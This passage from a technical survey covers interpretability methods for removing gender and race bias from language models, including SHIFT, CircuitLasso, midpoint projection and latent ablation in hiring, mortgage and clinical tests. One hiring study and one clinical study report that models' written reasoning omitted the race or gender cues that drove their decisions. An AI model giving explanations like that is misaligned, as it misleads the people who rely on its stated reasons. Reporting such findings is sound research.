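4. **Retrain the readout**, if desired, on the same biased biographies.

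The table gives accuracy (%) on the balanced test set. The gender column compares the classifier's answers with the gender labels, counting "nurse" as female, so a classifier that ignores gender scores 50. The last two columns are calculated from the profession and gender columns. If C is the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and R is the accuracy on female professors and male nurses, both as fractions, then profession accuracy is (C + R)/2 and gender accuracy is (C + 1 − R)/2. Solving these two equations gives C and R.

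| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Male professors, female nurses (C) | Female professors, male nurses (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99 | 25 |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 99 | 52 |
| 55 latents ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 93 | 85 |
| Latents ablated, readout retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95 | 91 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92 | 94 |

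Ablating the latents lowered accuracy by about 7 points on the biographies that fit the stereotype and raised it by about 60 on the others. Retraining is a demanding test because gender still predicts the label perfectly in the training set, so a new readout would benefit from any gender signal left in h. The retrained readout relied on gender slightly less than before, so the ablation had removed most of the gender information that a linear readout would learn to use. However, Marks and colleagues did not report a separate probe for gender, and a non-linear probe might still detect it in h.

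The team could not interpret the neurons well enough to judge their relevance, so it used the balanced gender labels to choose the 55 with the largest effect on gender predictions. This gave the neurons an advantage in the comparison, but the classifier still got almost half of the female professors and male nurses wrong. Machine-learning researchers gave the most influential neurons an average interpretability rating of 36 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for the most influential latents.

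When the team used gender labels to choose 55 latents in the same way, profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%, compared with 76.0% for the latents chosen by human judgement. A reader can sometimes tell from the text that activates a latent whether the latent also carries evidence about profession, but cannot tell this from its effect on gender predictions.

### SHIFT as a benchmark

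Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned this experiment into a test of SAEs. The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base).

A_base is the biased classifier's profession accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label. The original SHIFT result, before retraining, gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The same calculation for neurons gives 0.44.

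To select latents automatically, Karvonen and colleagues scored each one against a linear probe with weights p:

(vᵢ · p) × (average fᵢ on positive examples − average fᵢ on negative examples).

A latent scores high if it pushes h in a direction the probe uses and is active more often, or more strongly, in one class than in the other, so a latent that is equally active in both classes scores zero however strongly the probe responds to it. In one version, a language model then replaced the human judge and rated how closely each latent related to gender and to profession. Its ratings agreed moderately with human labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Benchmark scores with and without this judge correlated at 0.81.

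Newer SAE designs, which keep only the largest activations or zero those below a learned threshold, scored higher than the standard design. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, they scored best with about 20 to 100 latents active at a time. They also performed well with an SAE at only one place in the network, whereas Marks and colleagues had used SAEs at many places.

S is based on profession accuracy, so it does not directly measure how much gender information remains. Karvonen and colleagues added a second test that does not need a biased dataset. They train a probe for each of several related classes, ablate the latents selected for one class, and check whether that class's probe loses accuracy while the other probes keep theirs. They describe how many latents to ablate as an open problem in both tests, and larger models required ablating more latents.

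### Larger models and simpler methods

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the gradient calculations with a sparse linear regression. Their method, CircuitLasso, trains a classifier directly on the latents of one layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A person then inspects the latents with the largest weights and sets the gender-related ones to zero. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908, not counting the time spent on interpretation.

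The table gives their results in percent. The concept bottleneck is a simpler baseline that describes each biography by its similarity to 20 task words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a readout on those 20 numbers.

| Method | Pythia-70M, profession | Pythia-70M, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, profession | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 61.9 | 24.4 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
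| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 67.7 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.5 | 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 | 88.7 | 96.9 | 91.5 |

Ablation alone was much less effective on the larger model. Gender accuracy fell to between 50 and 53%, so the classifiers had largely stopped using gender, but they still got about a fifth of the professions wrong. Retraining raised profession accuracy above 95%, so enough information about profession had survived the ablation, but the old readout could not use it properly.

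The advantage over simpler methods also shrank. On Pythia-70M, retrained SHIFT beat the concept bottleneck by 21 points in the worst group. On Gemma-2-9B, the concept bottleneck matched or beat both retrained methods on that measure without using an SAE. However, the concept bottleneck requires someone to choose 20 words, and professors and nurses are easy to describe in words unrelated to gender.

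### What dictionary size does

An SAE's loss and size limit how closely its latents correspond to human concepts. Suppose the directions for "woman" and "nurse" are orthogonal unit vectors u and v. A male professor has h = 0 and a female nurse has h = u + v. Two separate latents reconstruct the nurse's h with activations of 1 and 1, which add 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single latent with the direction (u + v)/√2 reconstructs it just as well with an activation of √2, which adds only about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favors a shared latent for concepts that occur together.

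**Merging.** A small dictionary may have one latent for female nurses but no separate latents for gender and nursing. Ablating the combined latent on a female nurse's biography removes her profession along with her gender. As with the neuron for "she supervises nursing students", no choice of latents to ablate can remove one and keep the other. At the dictionary size Marks and colleagues used, at least some latents for gender and for nursing were separate.

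**Splitting.** A large dictionary can divide one concept among many latents, such as one for "she", one for women's first names and one for words like "née". Removing the concept then requires finding all of them. If ten latents each covered a different tenth of the women's biographies and none of the men's, ablating nine would leave a gender score with an AUROC of only 0.55, but that score would still identify every woman in the remaining tenth. The 55 latents that SHIFT ablated are consistent with splitting, but they came from many places in the model, so their number does not measure how much splitting occurred.

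**Absorption.** A large dictionary can also have latents for all of "woman", "nurse" and "female nurse". Activating the "female nurse" latent alone incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than activating the other two, so the "woman" latent does not activate on female nurses, though it does on other women. The "female nurse" latent has absorbed those cases. The table shows h after two possible edits.

| Biography | Before | "Woman" ablated | "Woman" and "female nurse" ablated |
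|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | u + v | u + v | 0 |
| Man, nurse | v | v | v |
| Woman, professor | u | 0 | 0 |
| Man, professor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the general latent hides gender among professors but leaves it fully visible among nurses. Ablating both latents makes female nurses look like professors but does not affect male nurses, so the edit creates a new error that depends on gender. Projecting out the direction u would have worked on all four biographies, so intervening on a finer unit is not always better.

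These examples follow from the loss, under simple assumptions about the features. The Bias in Bios experiments did not measure how often merging, splitting or absorption affects gender latents, but Muhamed and colleagues tested the effect of missing latents by keeping only the first 4,096 of the 32,768 latents in each Pythia-70M dictionary and repeating SHIFT. Profession accuracy after ablation fell from 88.5% to 80.5%, gender accuracy rose from 54.0% to 68.2%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 76.0% to 48.6%. Retraining the readout raised worst-group accuracy only to 57.1%. A dictionary trained at the smaller size would use its latents differently from one cut down to that size, so the experiment shows the effect of missing latents, not of merging.

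Training the SAEs further on relevant text recovered most of the lost accuracy. Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text and continued training both the full and the reduced SAEs on it. Accuracy in the worst group recovered to 78.8% with the reduced SAEs. With the full SAEs, it reached 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for the general-purpose SAEs.

The last comparison may overstate the benefit of the specialised SAEs. Muhamed and colleagues selected latents by their effect on gender predictions in balanced data and used profession accuracy on a development set to choose how many to ablate. The figures for the general-purpose SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with 55 hand-picked latents.

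### Building one direction from many latents

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, use latents to find a direction and then edit the direction instead of the latents. They worked with image vectors from CLIP and an SAE with 16,384 latents. The method, select-and-project, has three steps:

1. **Select 16 latents that encode gender.** One way is to compare each latent's distribution of values, before its threshold is applied, between images of men and images of women, and keep the latents whose distributions differ most.
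2. **Combine them.** Train a logistic regression to predict gender from those 16 values, and use its weights aᵢ to add up the latents' encoder vectors eᵢ (the rows of W_E): d = Σ aᵢeᵢ.
3. **Project.** Remove the part of every h that lies along d.

Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that the latents are composites, such as "human and male" or "human and female". Zeroing both would also remove what they share, including features of hair and eyes. In a weighted sum with opposite signs, the shared part cancels:

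(human + male) − (human + female) = male − female.

They offer this as an intuition and did not measure the composition of the latents.

The main test was on CelebA, with gender as the attribute and hair colour as the task. They retrieved the 500 images that best matched a text query and measured how far the mix of men and women differed from that of the dataset, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two match. For hair colour, they report the lowest AUROC across the combinations of gender and label. All the edits in the table select latents by the same method.

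| Edit | Gender skew in retrieval (KL) | Hair colour, worst-group AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Subtract the 16 latents' contributions | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Project out all 16 encoder vectors | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Project out the one combined direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Subtracting the latents' contributions halved the skew but left hair-colour prediction in the worst group close to chance. Removing the subspace of 16 encoder vectors reduced the skew most, by 69%, but also harmed task performance. Removing the single direction left task performance almost unchanged but reduced the skew by only 30%.

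Bărbălau and colleagues report that their method improves fairness by a factor of up to 3.2 over conventional use of an SAE. The conventional method in that comparison subtracts latents selected by a linear probe, an edit that raised the skew to 0.260, more than double its value with no edit. The combined direction leaves more skew than subtracting latents chosen by the better selection method.

Restricting the direction to 16 latents seems to help. The usual direction, learned from the full image vectors, preserved the task equally well but increased the skew to 0.146. This may be because a direction limited to gender-related latents is less likely to pick up other differences between the photographs of men and women.

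The combined direction consists of classifier weights, as in iterative nullspace projection, so removing it does not equalise the group means, and a new linear probe could still predict gender. The method also currently handles only binary attributes.

### Selection by attribution and by correlation

Choosing which latents to edit remains difficult. Shan and Mueller compared two criteria on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. The model received lists of eight names or professions and had to write a race, gender or education level after each one. They tested recognition with 400 names, 50 for each combination of four races and two genders, and bias with 41 professions.

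They measured bias in professions with

KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c)/R(c)),

where P(c) is the share of the model's answers in category c and R(c) is a reference share. For race and gender, the reference gives every group an equal share. For education, it comes from US labour statistics.

**Attribution** ranks latents by their effect on the log-probability of the model's answer, estimated with the same kind of averaged gradients as SHIFT, so it can select a latent that changes the answer even if it is active on every item. **Correlation** ranks latents by how closely their activation follows the demographic label across items, so it can select a latent that responds reliably to Hispanic names but doesn't affect what the model writes.

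Shan and Mueller set the top 100 latents per layer under each criterion to zero at the last token before the answer. In separate tests, they did this only to the latents in both lists, and only to the attribution latents that were not in the correlation list. The table shows the main results.

| Task used to choose latents | Criterion | Name accuracy (%) | Bias in professions (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
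| Race, no ablation | – | 94.9 | 0.910 |
| Race of names | Attribution | 92.9 | 0.599 |
| Race of names | Correlation | 95.2 | 1.125 |
| Race of names | In both lists | 95.1 | 1.784 |
| Race of professions | Attribution | 94.3 | 0.700 |
| Race of professions | Correlation | 81.1 | 1.011 |
| Gender, no ablation | – | 87.3 | 0.686 |
| Gender of names | Attribution | 88.0 | 0.644 |
| Gender of names | Correlation | 87.5 | 0.656 |
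| Gender of professions | Attribution | 87.3 | 0.662 |
| Gender of professions | Correlation | 87.6 | 0.690 |

Attribution on names gave the best race result, cutting bias by 34.2% and lowering name accuracy by 2.1% of its original value. The same criterion cut gender bias by 6.1% and slightly improved name recognition. But ablating the race latents found in both lists raised bias by 96%. Correlation on professions raised bias by 11.1% and lowered name accuracy by 14.5%.

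Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on independent mechanisms, and that race is more entangled with recognition than gender is. The race results support a partial separation, because one choice of latents changed the answers about professions much more than those about names. However, the same mechanism could still serve both tasks. Names may give the model strong evidence about race through many latents, so losing some of them changes its answers little, while professions give only weak evidence, so those answers change easily.

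The drop in gender bias came almost entirely from three of the 41 professions. The average bias score fell by 0.042, a total of about 1.72 across all professions. The scores for cook, CEO and supervisor fell by 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54, which adds up to 1.67. Most other scores did not change, and the model was asked about each profession only eight times. The drop in racial bias was spread across more professions but was uneven. Bias fell sharply for sheriff, engineer and cashier and rose for janitor, sewer and carpenter.

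### Why education behaved differently

For education, the ranking of the two criteria reversed. Ablating the latents selected by attribution raised the bias score by 75.5%, while ablating those selected by correlation lowered it by 30.7%. After attribution-based ablation, the model tended to answer "Bachelor" whatever the profession. Its answers for teachers went from 75% Bachelor and 25% Master to 100% Bachelor, and its answers for counsellors went from mostly Master to 86% Bachelor. Shan and Mueller call this prior collapse. They argue that the ablated latents had linked professions to qualifications, and that without them the model defaulted to the most common answer.

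After correlation-based ablation, the answers were more spread out and, on average, closer to the labour statistics. However, a lower score did not always mean a more sensible answer. For example, the model assigned 12% of teachers only a high-school education, which it had not done before the ablation.

It also matters whether the link between a profession and an attribute is legitimate. Professions often require a particular degree, so the latents that most influence the answer are likely to carry real task information. Under the equal-shares reference, any link between a profession and a racial or gender group counts as bias, so removing influential latents tends to improve the score.

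The top attribution latents for race and gender responded to dates and numbers, technical terms and programming syntax, not to demographic words. Shan and Mueller interpret them as markers of formal language that the model associates with competence and, through it, with particular groups. They could also be general-purpose latents that help the model complete a structured list. Two results fit this second explanation. Ablating latents chosen by attribution made the output 30% less predictable to another language model on average, compared with 4% for latents chosen by correlation. Ablating the latents that attribution chose for education also lowered gender bias to 0.619, further than any of the latents chosen for gender did. But predictability fell by only 3.4% for the best race result, so general disruption is a less likely explanation there.

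Results on Winogender, a test that uses ordinary sentences, are also evidence against disruption as the whole explanation. The task is to identify which person a pronoun refers to, and in 240 of the 720 sentences the correct answer goes against the stereotype for the occupation. Ablating the latents chosen by attribution for the gender of professions raised accuracy on those 240 sentences from 69.6% to 79.6%, and overall accuracy from 78.5% to 81.4%. The other three ways of choosing latents did almost as well on the 240 sentences, with accuracies of 78.3% to 78.9%.

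The results depended heavily on the prompt format. When the model had to write the label before the name or profession, every race ablation lowered name accuracy and raised racial bias, and the gender ablations reduced bias but also lowered accuracy. In that format, attribution selects latents by their effect on the probability of the name or profession, not of the demographic label.

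## Tests on language models in hiring and clinical tasks

Shan and Mueller's prompts contained little more than a list of names or professions. A model that screens job applicants or reads hospital notes receives far more text, in which a person's race or gender is one detail among many. An edit that works on short lists may fail on these longer texts, or may worsen the decision while reducing the bias.

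### Hiring gaps that appear with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took 111 real résumés of information-technology workers and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Versions of each résumé differed only in the name and pronouns, which signalled a Black or White man or woman, so any gap in interview rates between versions is an effect of that signal alone.

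Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. In short prompts, this was enough to keep the racial gap to about 2 percentage points or less in all four open-weight models. The team then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location, a description of the company's culture from its careers page and, in some tests, an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These additions produced gaps of up to 12 points. With text about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

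The gaps were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed them, but adding the top-10% instruction brought them back. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés depended on the demographic signal, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

All the gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, even after the team deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), which covers 29 models and 177 occupations, also reports an advantage for female and Black candidates and a penalty for disabled candidates. But the direction of the gap varies between generations of models. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, OpenAI's models favoured White candidates by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black candidates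 by 0.61 points in 2024, and had no racial gap in 2026. A model with no gap in one audit may show one under a different prompt, as the models in the résumé tests did.

### Moving every candidate to the midpoint

To remove the gaps from the open-weight models, Karvonen and Marks edited h directly. They estimated the directions for race and gender on a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios, so the edit had to transfer to real résumés. Let r₊ and r₋ be the average activations of the two groups at one layer. For each attribute, the edit has three steps:

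1. Divide each entry of r₊ − r₋ by that entry's standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction u.
2. Find the midpoint between the two groups along u: b = (u·r₊ + u·r₋)/2.
3. At every layer and every token (a word or part of a word), replace h with

h′ = h − (u·h − b)u.

For a single attribute, u·h′ equals b on every input, so candidates do not differ along u. The full edit subtracts one such term for race and one for gender.

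The midpoint matters because group averages can lie far from zero. Suppose the two groups average 52 and 48 along u (invented numbers). The edit would move an activation at 53 to the midpoint, 50, while projecting out u would move it to 0, a value the later layers may never have received in training. In preliminary tests, setting the component along u to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but severely damaged the Gemma-3 models, whose activations are unusually large.

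This edit is not a full linear erasure. Step 1 rescales each entry separately, so u usually doesn't point exactly along r₊ − r₋. Removing u therefore leaves some difference between the group means, and by the equal-means theorem a new linear probe could still predict race. The edit was meant to stop race from affecting the decision rather than to remove it from h.

### Remaining gaps and costs

After the edit, the gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5 points, across different companies and with the top-10% instruction. The table shows the edit's side effects in percent. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last two columns show the share of candidates the model accepted before and after the edit.

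| Model | MMLU | Accepted, short prompts | Accepted, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 86.9 → 85.5 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 → 75.2 | 95.2 → 94.9 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 → 76.2 | 92.8 → 94.6 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 → 69.5 | 85.6 → 84.9 | 53.5 → 67.0 |

General ability scores fell by less than half a point in two models and by 3.7 points in the smallest. In short prompts, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

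Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If race and gender each produced a gap of 12 points and the two added up, the most favoured group would be 12 points above the average, and raising everyone to that group's rate would add only 12 points. The edit must also have made this model less strict in general, perhaps because u overlaps with features it uses to judge candidates.

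The experiment also does not measure which candidates deserved an interview. It shows that the edited models treat matched candidates alike and, in most cases, accept a similar share, but it does not show whether they still choose the better candidates.

### College names as a racial cue

In another test, the résumés had no names but listed membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, D.C., Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta, and the colleges in each pair have broadly comparable academic standing.

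The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the midpoint edit removed most of the gap. This is some evidence that the gap came at least partly from race, although a college's name can also suggest prestige or region. The edit used race directions from artificial scenarios unrelated to these colleges, so it should have had little effect if the gap had come from prestige alone.

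### A race subspace tied to its prompt

Two months earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025) reported much poorer transfer in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They had smaller models, mainly Gemma 2B, make decisions about fictional university and job applicants whose names signalled one of four races. Gemma favoured White and Asian applicants, and telling it not to discriminate either made the bias worse or caused it to reject nearly everyone.

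They searched for a subspace of h that holds race. For a pair of applicants s and t, with P the projection onto a candidate subspace, they replaced t's representation with

h′ = (I − P)h_t + P h_s.

This keeps the part of t outside the subspace and replaces the part inside it with the corresponding part of s. Training adjusted the subspace to make the model's answer match the one it gave when s's name replaced t's name in the text. The best version used 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, at one middle layer and the last token of the prompt. It reproduced the effect of changing the name in up to 85% of test pairs.

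To reduce bias, they replaced the part of h inside the subspace with its average over applicants of all races. They measured bias as the standard deviation of yes-or-no decisions across the four races for applicants with the same qualifications, on a scale from 0 to 50. The table shows the results of applying a subspace learned on university admissions to other prompts.

| Prompts | Bias before | Bias after | Accepted before (%) | Accepted after (%) |
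|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, same format | 13.5 | 5.8 | 55 | 60 |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 66 | 70 |
| Admissions, as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 41 | 4 |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | 54 | 74 |

The subspace transferred from admissions prompts to hiring prompts, but not from prompts written in sentences to prompts written as a bulleted list. Bias fell in the list format only because the model rejected almost every applicant. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole hidden state h worked about as well (5.1), so the improvement did not depend on finding the right subspace. The subspace transferred even less well in Llama 3.2 3B.

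The midpoint edit moved h along one line per attribute at every layer and token, while this edit replaced 500 dimensions at a single point. A subspace that large, trained to reproduce decisions on one kind of prompt, can easily include features specific to that kind of prompt. Deleting the subspace made Gemma reject every job applicant, but so did deleting 500 random dimensions. However, the midpoint edit was also tested on models at least four times larger, which may represent race more consistently.

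### Demographic words and the direction for expertise

These experiments change a model's decisions but don't show which task features race or gender acts through. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for one such feature, the model's representation of how expert a person is. Expertise is a legitimate basis for hiring someone or for deciding how technical an answer should be.

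They wrote sentences that an expert might say ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and sentences that a novice might say. The difference between the average activations for the two sets, at a middle layer, gives a direction e. A person's expertise score is the component of h along it:

E = h·e / |e|.

The researchers added multiples of e to h to check that the models use this direction. This made answers to work-related questions more complex, and subtracting e made them simpler. Naming a relevant profession also raised E for nearly all 20 professions tested.

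One test varied only a demographic phrase at the end of a question, such as "For reference, I'm a woman". Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender.

If v is the change in h when the demographic phrase changes, the shift in E is v·e/|e|. This has the same form as w·v in the opening section, with the expertise direction e in place of the readout w. A nonzero shift means that the attribute moves the representation along a task feature in the middle of the network, which probing alone cannot show. Correlation in the test data cannot explain the shift, because every question appears with every group.

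The evidence for race and gender is weaker than this account suggests. The paper's main text describes differences between these groups, but according to the caption of the chart that displays them, none are significant. Differences by income are clearer, but income also affected the reading level of the answers, so these differences don't show a bias confined to the representation. The direction e is also not specific to expertise, since it has a high cosine similarity with directions for other work-related traits, such as leadership. Any added self-description might also move h somewhat along e, and a comparison with neutral phrases, such as "I'm left-handed", would show how much.

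The results on hiring are mixed too. Fuentes and Mueller used the same 111 résumés with a simpler prompt. Steering along e or against it changed the share of candidates hired:

| Model | Steered against e (%) | No steering (%) | Steered along e (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8 | 49.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2 | 95.3 | 98.9 |

In the Gemma models, accepted candidates had higher expertise scores than rejected ones. In Llama, rejected candidates often had the higher scores, although moving h along e still made Llama hire more people. Neither hiring rates nor expertise scores differed significantly by race or gender in this task. The direction e therefore affects hiring decisions, but the experiment does not show that race or gender affects them through e.

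### Equal mortgage decisions with a race direction inside

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested whether a model whose outputs are equal across races can still hold a race signal that could change those outputs. They gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. Approval rates were almost identical, at 27.1% and 27.3%, and the decisions differed in only 22 pairs.

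The average difference in h between the two members of a pair nevertheless grew with each layer until just before the last. The researchers added multiples of this difference to h for 32 approved applicants with White names, pushing each towards the Black average. At layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the difference turned almost every approval into a denial. In later layers, similar pushes had little effect. Pushing towards either racial average rarely turned a denial into an approval.

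This push is far larger than any change a name causes by itself. The average difference is about 1% of the size of a typical h, so multiplying it by 40 gives a push about 40% of the size of h. As a control, the researchers built differences from pairs of names of the same race, and these flipped far fewer decisions. But these differences are also much shorter, so the same multiplier gives a weaker push. The control therefore does not establish that race, rather than the size of the push, caused the denials.

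Tests with different prompts give more practical evidence that the equal outcome is fragile. An automated search found instructions that never mentioned race but produced a large gap in approval rates. One instruction asked the model to consider whether an applicant's presentation, including the name, suggested credibility. With that instruction, the model approved 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names.

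The race direction also had different effects in other models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked in later layers and mainly changed decisions about applicants with Black names. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable changes.

Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders to look for a representation of race at four layers of Gemma-3, controlling for the financial details. None of the latents that differed most between Black and White names was recognisably connected with race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the information may be spread over many latents, or that dictionaries of about 16,000 entries may be too small to isolate it.

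### Where a clinical model stores gender and race

Medical text offers some evidence that race is more spread out than gender in a model's hidden layers. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked the language model OLMo-7B to write short descriptions of invented patients. The model made 98% of sarcoidosis patients female, compared with about 64% of real patients in the United States.

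The team took the activations at the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied them to the name of the disease in a prompt for a vignette. They copied activations in the MLP blocks, the parts of the network that process each token separately. At one middle layer, copying them at double strength or more made every patient male. For race, early and middle layers both had an effect, but no single layer worked as well as that one did for gender. Copying into several neighbouring layers together worked better than copying into one.

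### A latent for race that also responds to cocaine

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents associated with race in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They passed hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mention race, through the models. They then recorded each latent's highest activation in each summary and trained a sparse linear probe on these values to predict whether the patient was Black or White.

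The most predictive latent in each model responded to phrases such as "African American". By itself, it distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It also responded to conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension, and to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

To test whether the latent affects the output, the researchers increased it while the models judged whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and by 80 in the 9B model. Increasing latents associated with White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a factor.

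They then tried removing the latent while the models wrote vignettes. The table gives the share of patients whom the models described as Black.

| Model | Condition | Before | Latent ablated | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Cocaine abuse | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 2B | Gestational hypertension | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 9B | Uterine fibroids | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

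Ablation worked better than the instruction in all three cases. However, the model's task is to state a race, so a latent that promotes the words "African American" has an unusually direct effect on the result. The test does not cover clinical judgements about patients whose race the model has already been given.

### The same latents on hospital notes

In a more realistic test, Ahsan and Wallace gave the models real hospital notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition, or described a patient in pain and asked whether to give medication. One version of each prompt stated that the patient was Black, and the other that the patient was White. For each version, the model's score for "no" is subtracted from its score for "yes", and the gap is the difference between the two results. A gap of 0.18 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to about 54%, and a gap of 0.51 would raise it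 to about 62%.

| Task | Model | Gap before ablation | Change in the yes–no score after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

Ablating every latent related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger, barely changed the scores. The racial gap fell by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for hypertension, and did not change in the other three tasks. Ablating race latents in five layers at once did no better. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks, although it overcorrected in the cocaine abuse task.

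Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be localised in simple tasks but more dispersed, and entangled with clinical concepts, in complex ones. If so, removing race in complex tasks would also ablate clinical concepts. A latent that responds to both "African American" and "cocaine" illustrates the problem, particularly when the task is to look for signs of cocaine abuse. The words that activate the latent are not enough to tell whether its response to "cocaine" is a racial association or evidence about the drug that happens to share a latent with race.

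### Neurons that write racial terms

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, studied individual MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each neuron has an activation aⱼ and a fixed output vector vⱼ, and the MLP block adds Σ aⱼvⱼ to h. A neuron is therefore closer to a latent than to a single entry of h. They trained probes for race on the last layer, searched the final four MLP blocks for neurons whose output vectors pointed in the probes' directions, and kept those that promoted words related to the racial group.

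Many of these neurons combined race with other concepts. One in Llama promoted "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "Jazz", and one in Mistral promoted both "Black" and "dark". Probes trained on explicit mentions of race identified neurons for group names. Probes trained on indirect cues, such as a patient's language or country of origin, mostly identified neurons for places and nationalities, with some overlap.

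To test the neurons' effect, the team asked each model to infer a patient's race from clinical sentences that contained only indirect cues. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The team then set the activations of neurons associated with the wrong answer to strongly negative values. Doing this to neurons found through explicit mentions eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models, and 75 to 100% of the new answers were correct. Neurons found through indirect cues had a weaker effect, even in Llama, where they had been more active. Stronger interventions made the models unstable, and at the highest setting 63% of Qwen's answers were unusable.

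The high success rates are weak evidence that the intervention changed how the model interpreted the cue. It may have changed only which word the model could produce. The model had three options, and the test covered only cases in which it had wrongly chosen "Asian". Blocking that word left two options, and "White" was correct for most of these patients. The experiment also concerns the end of the network and a task in which race is the answer, so it provides little evidence about how race affects a medical decision in the middle layers.

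### Why a direction might work where a latent does not

The midpoint edit nearly closed the racial gap in hiring, while ablating race latents hardly changed it in hospital notes. The two experiments differ in much more than the size of the unit:

| | Karvonen and Marks | Ahsan and Wallace, hospital notes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One direction per attribute | Seven or nine latents |
| Where | Every layer | One middle layer, or five layers |
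| Models | 12 to 27 billion parameters | 2 and 9 billion parameters |
| Racial cue | Name or college | Race stated in the text |
| Measure | Difference in interview rates | Difference in yes–no scores |
| Effect of an instruction | Failed in realistic prompts | Reduced the gap in four of five tasks |

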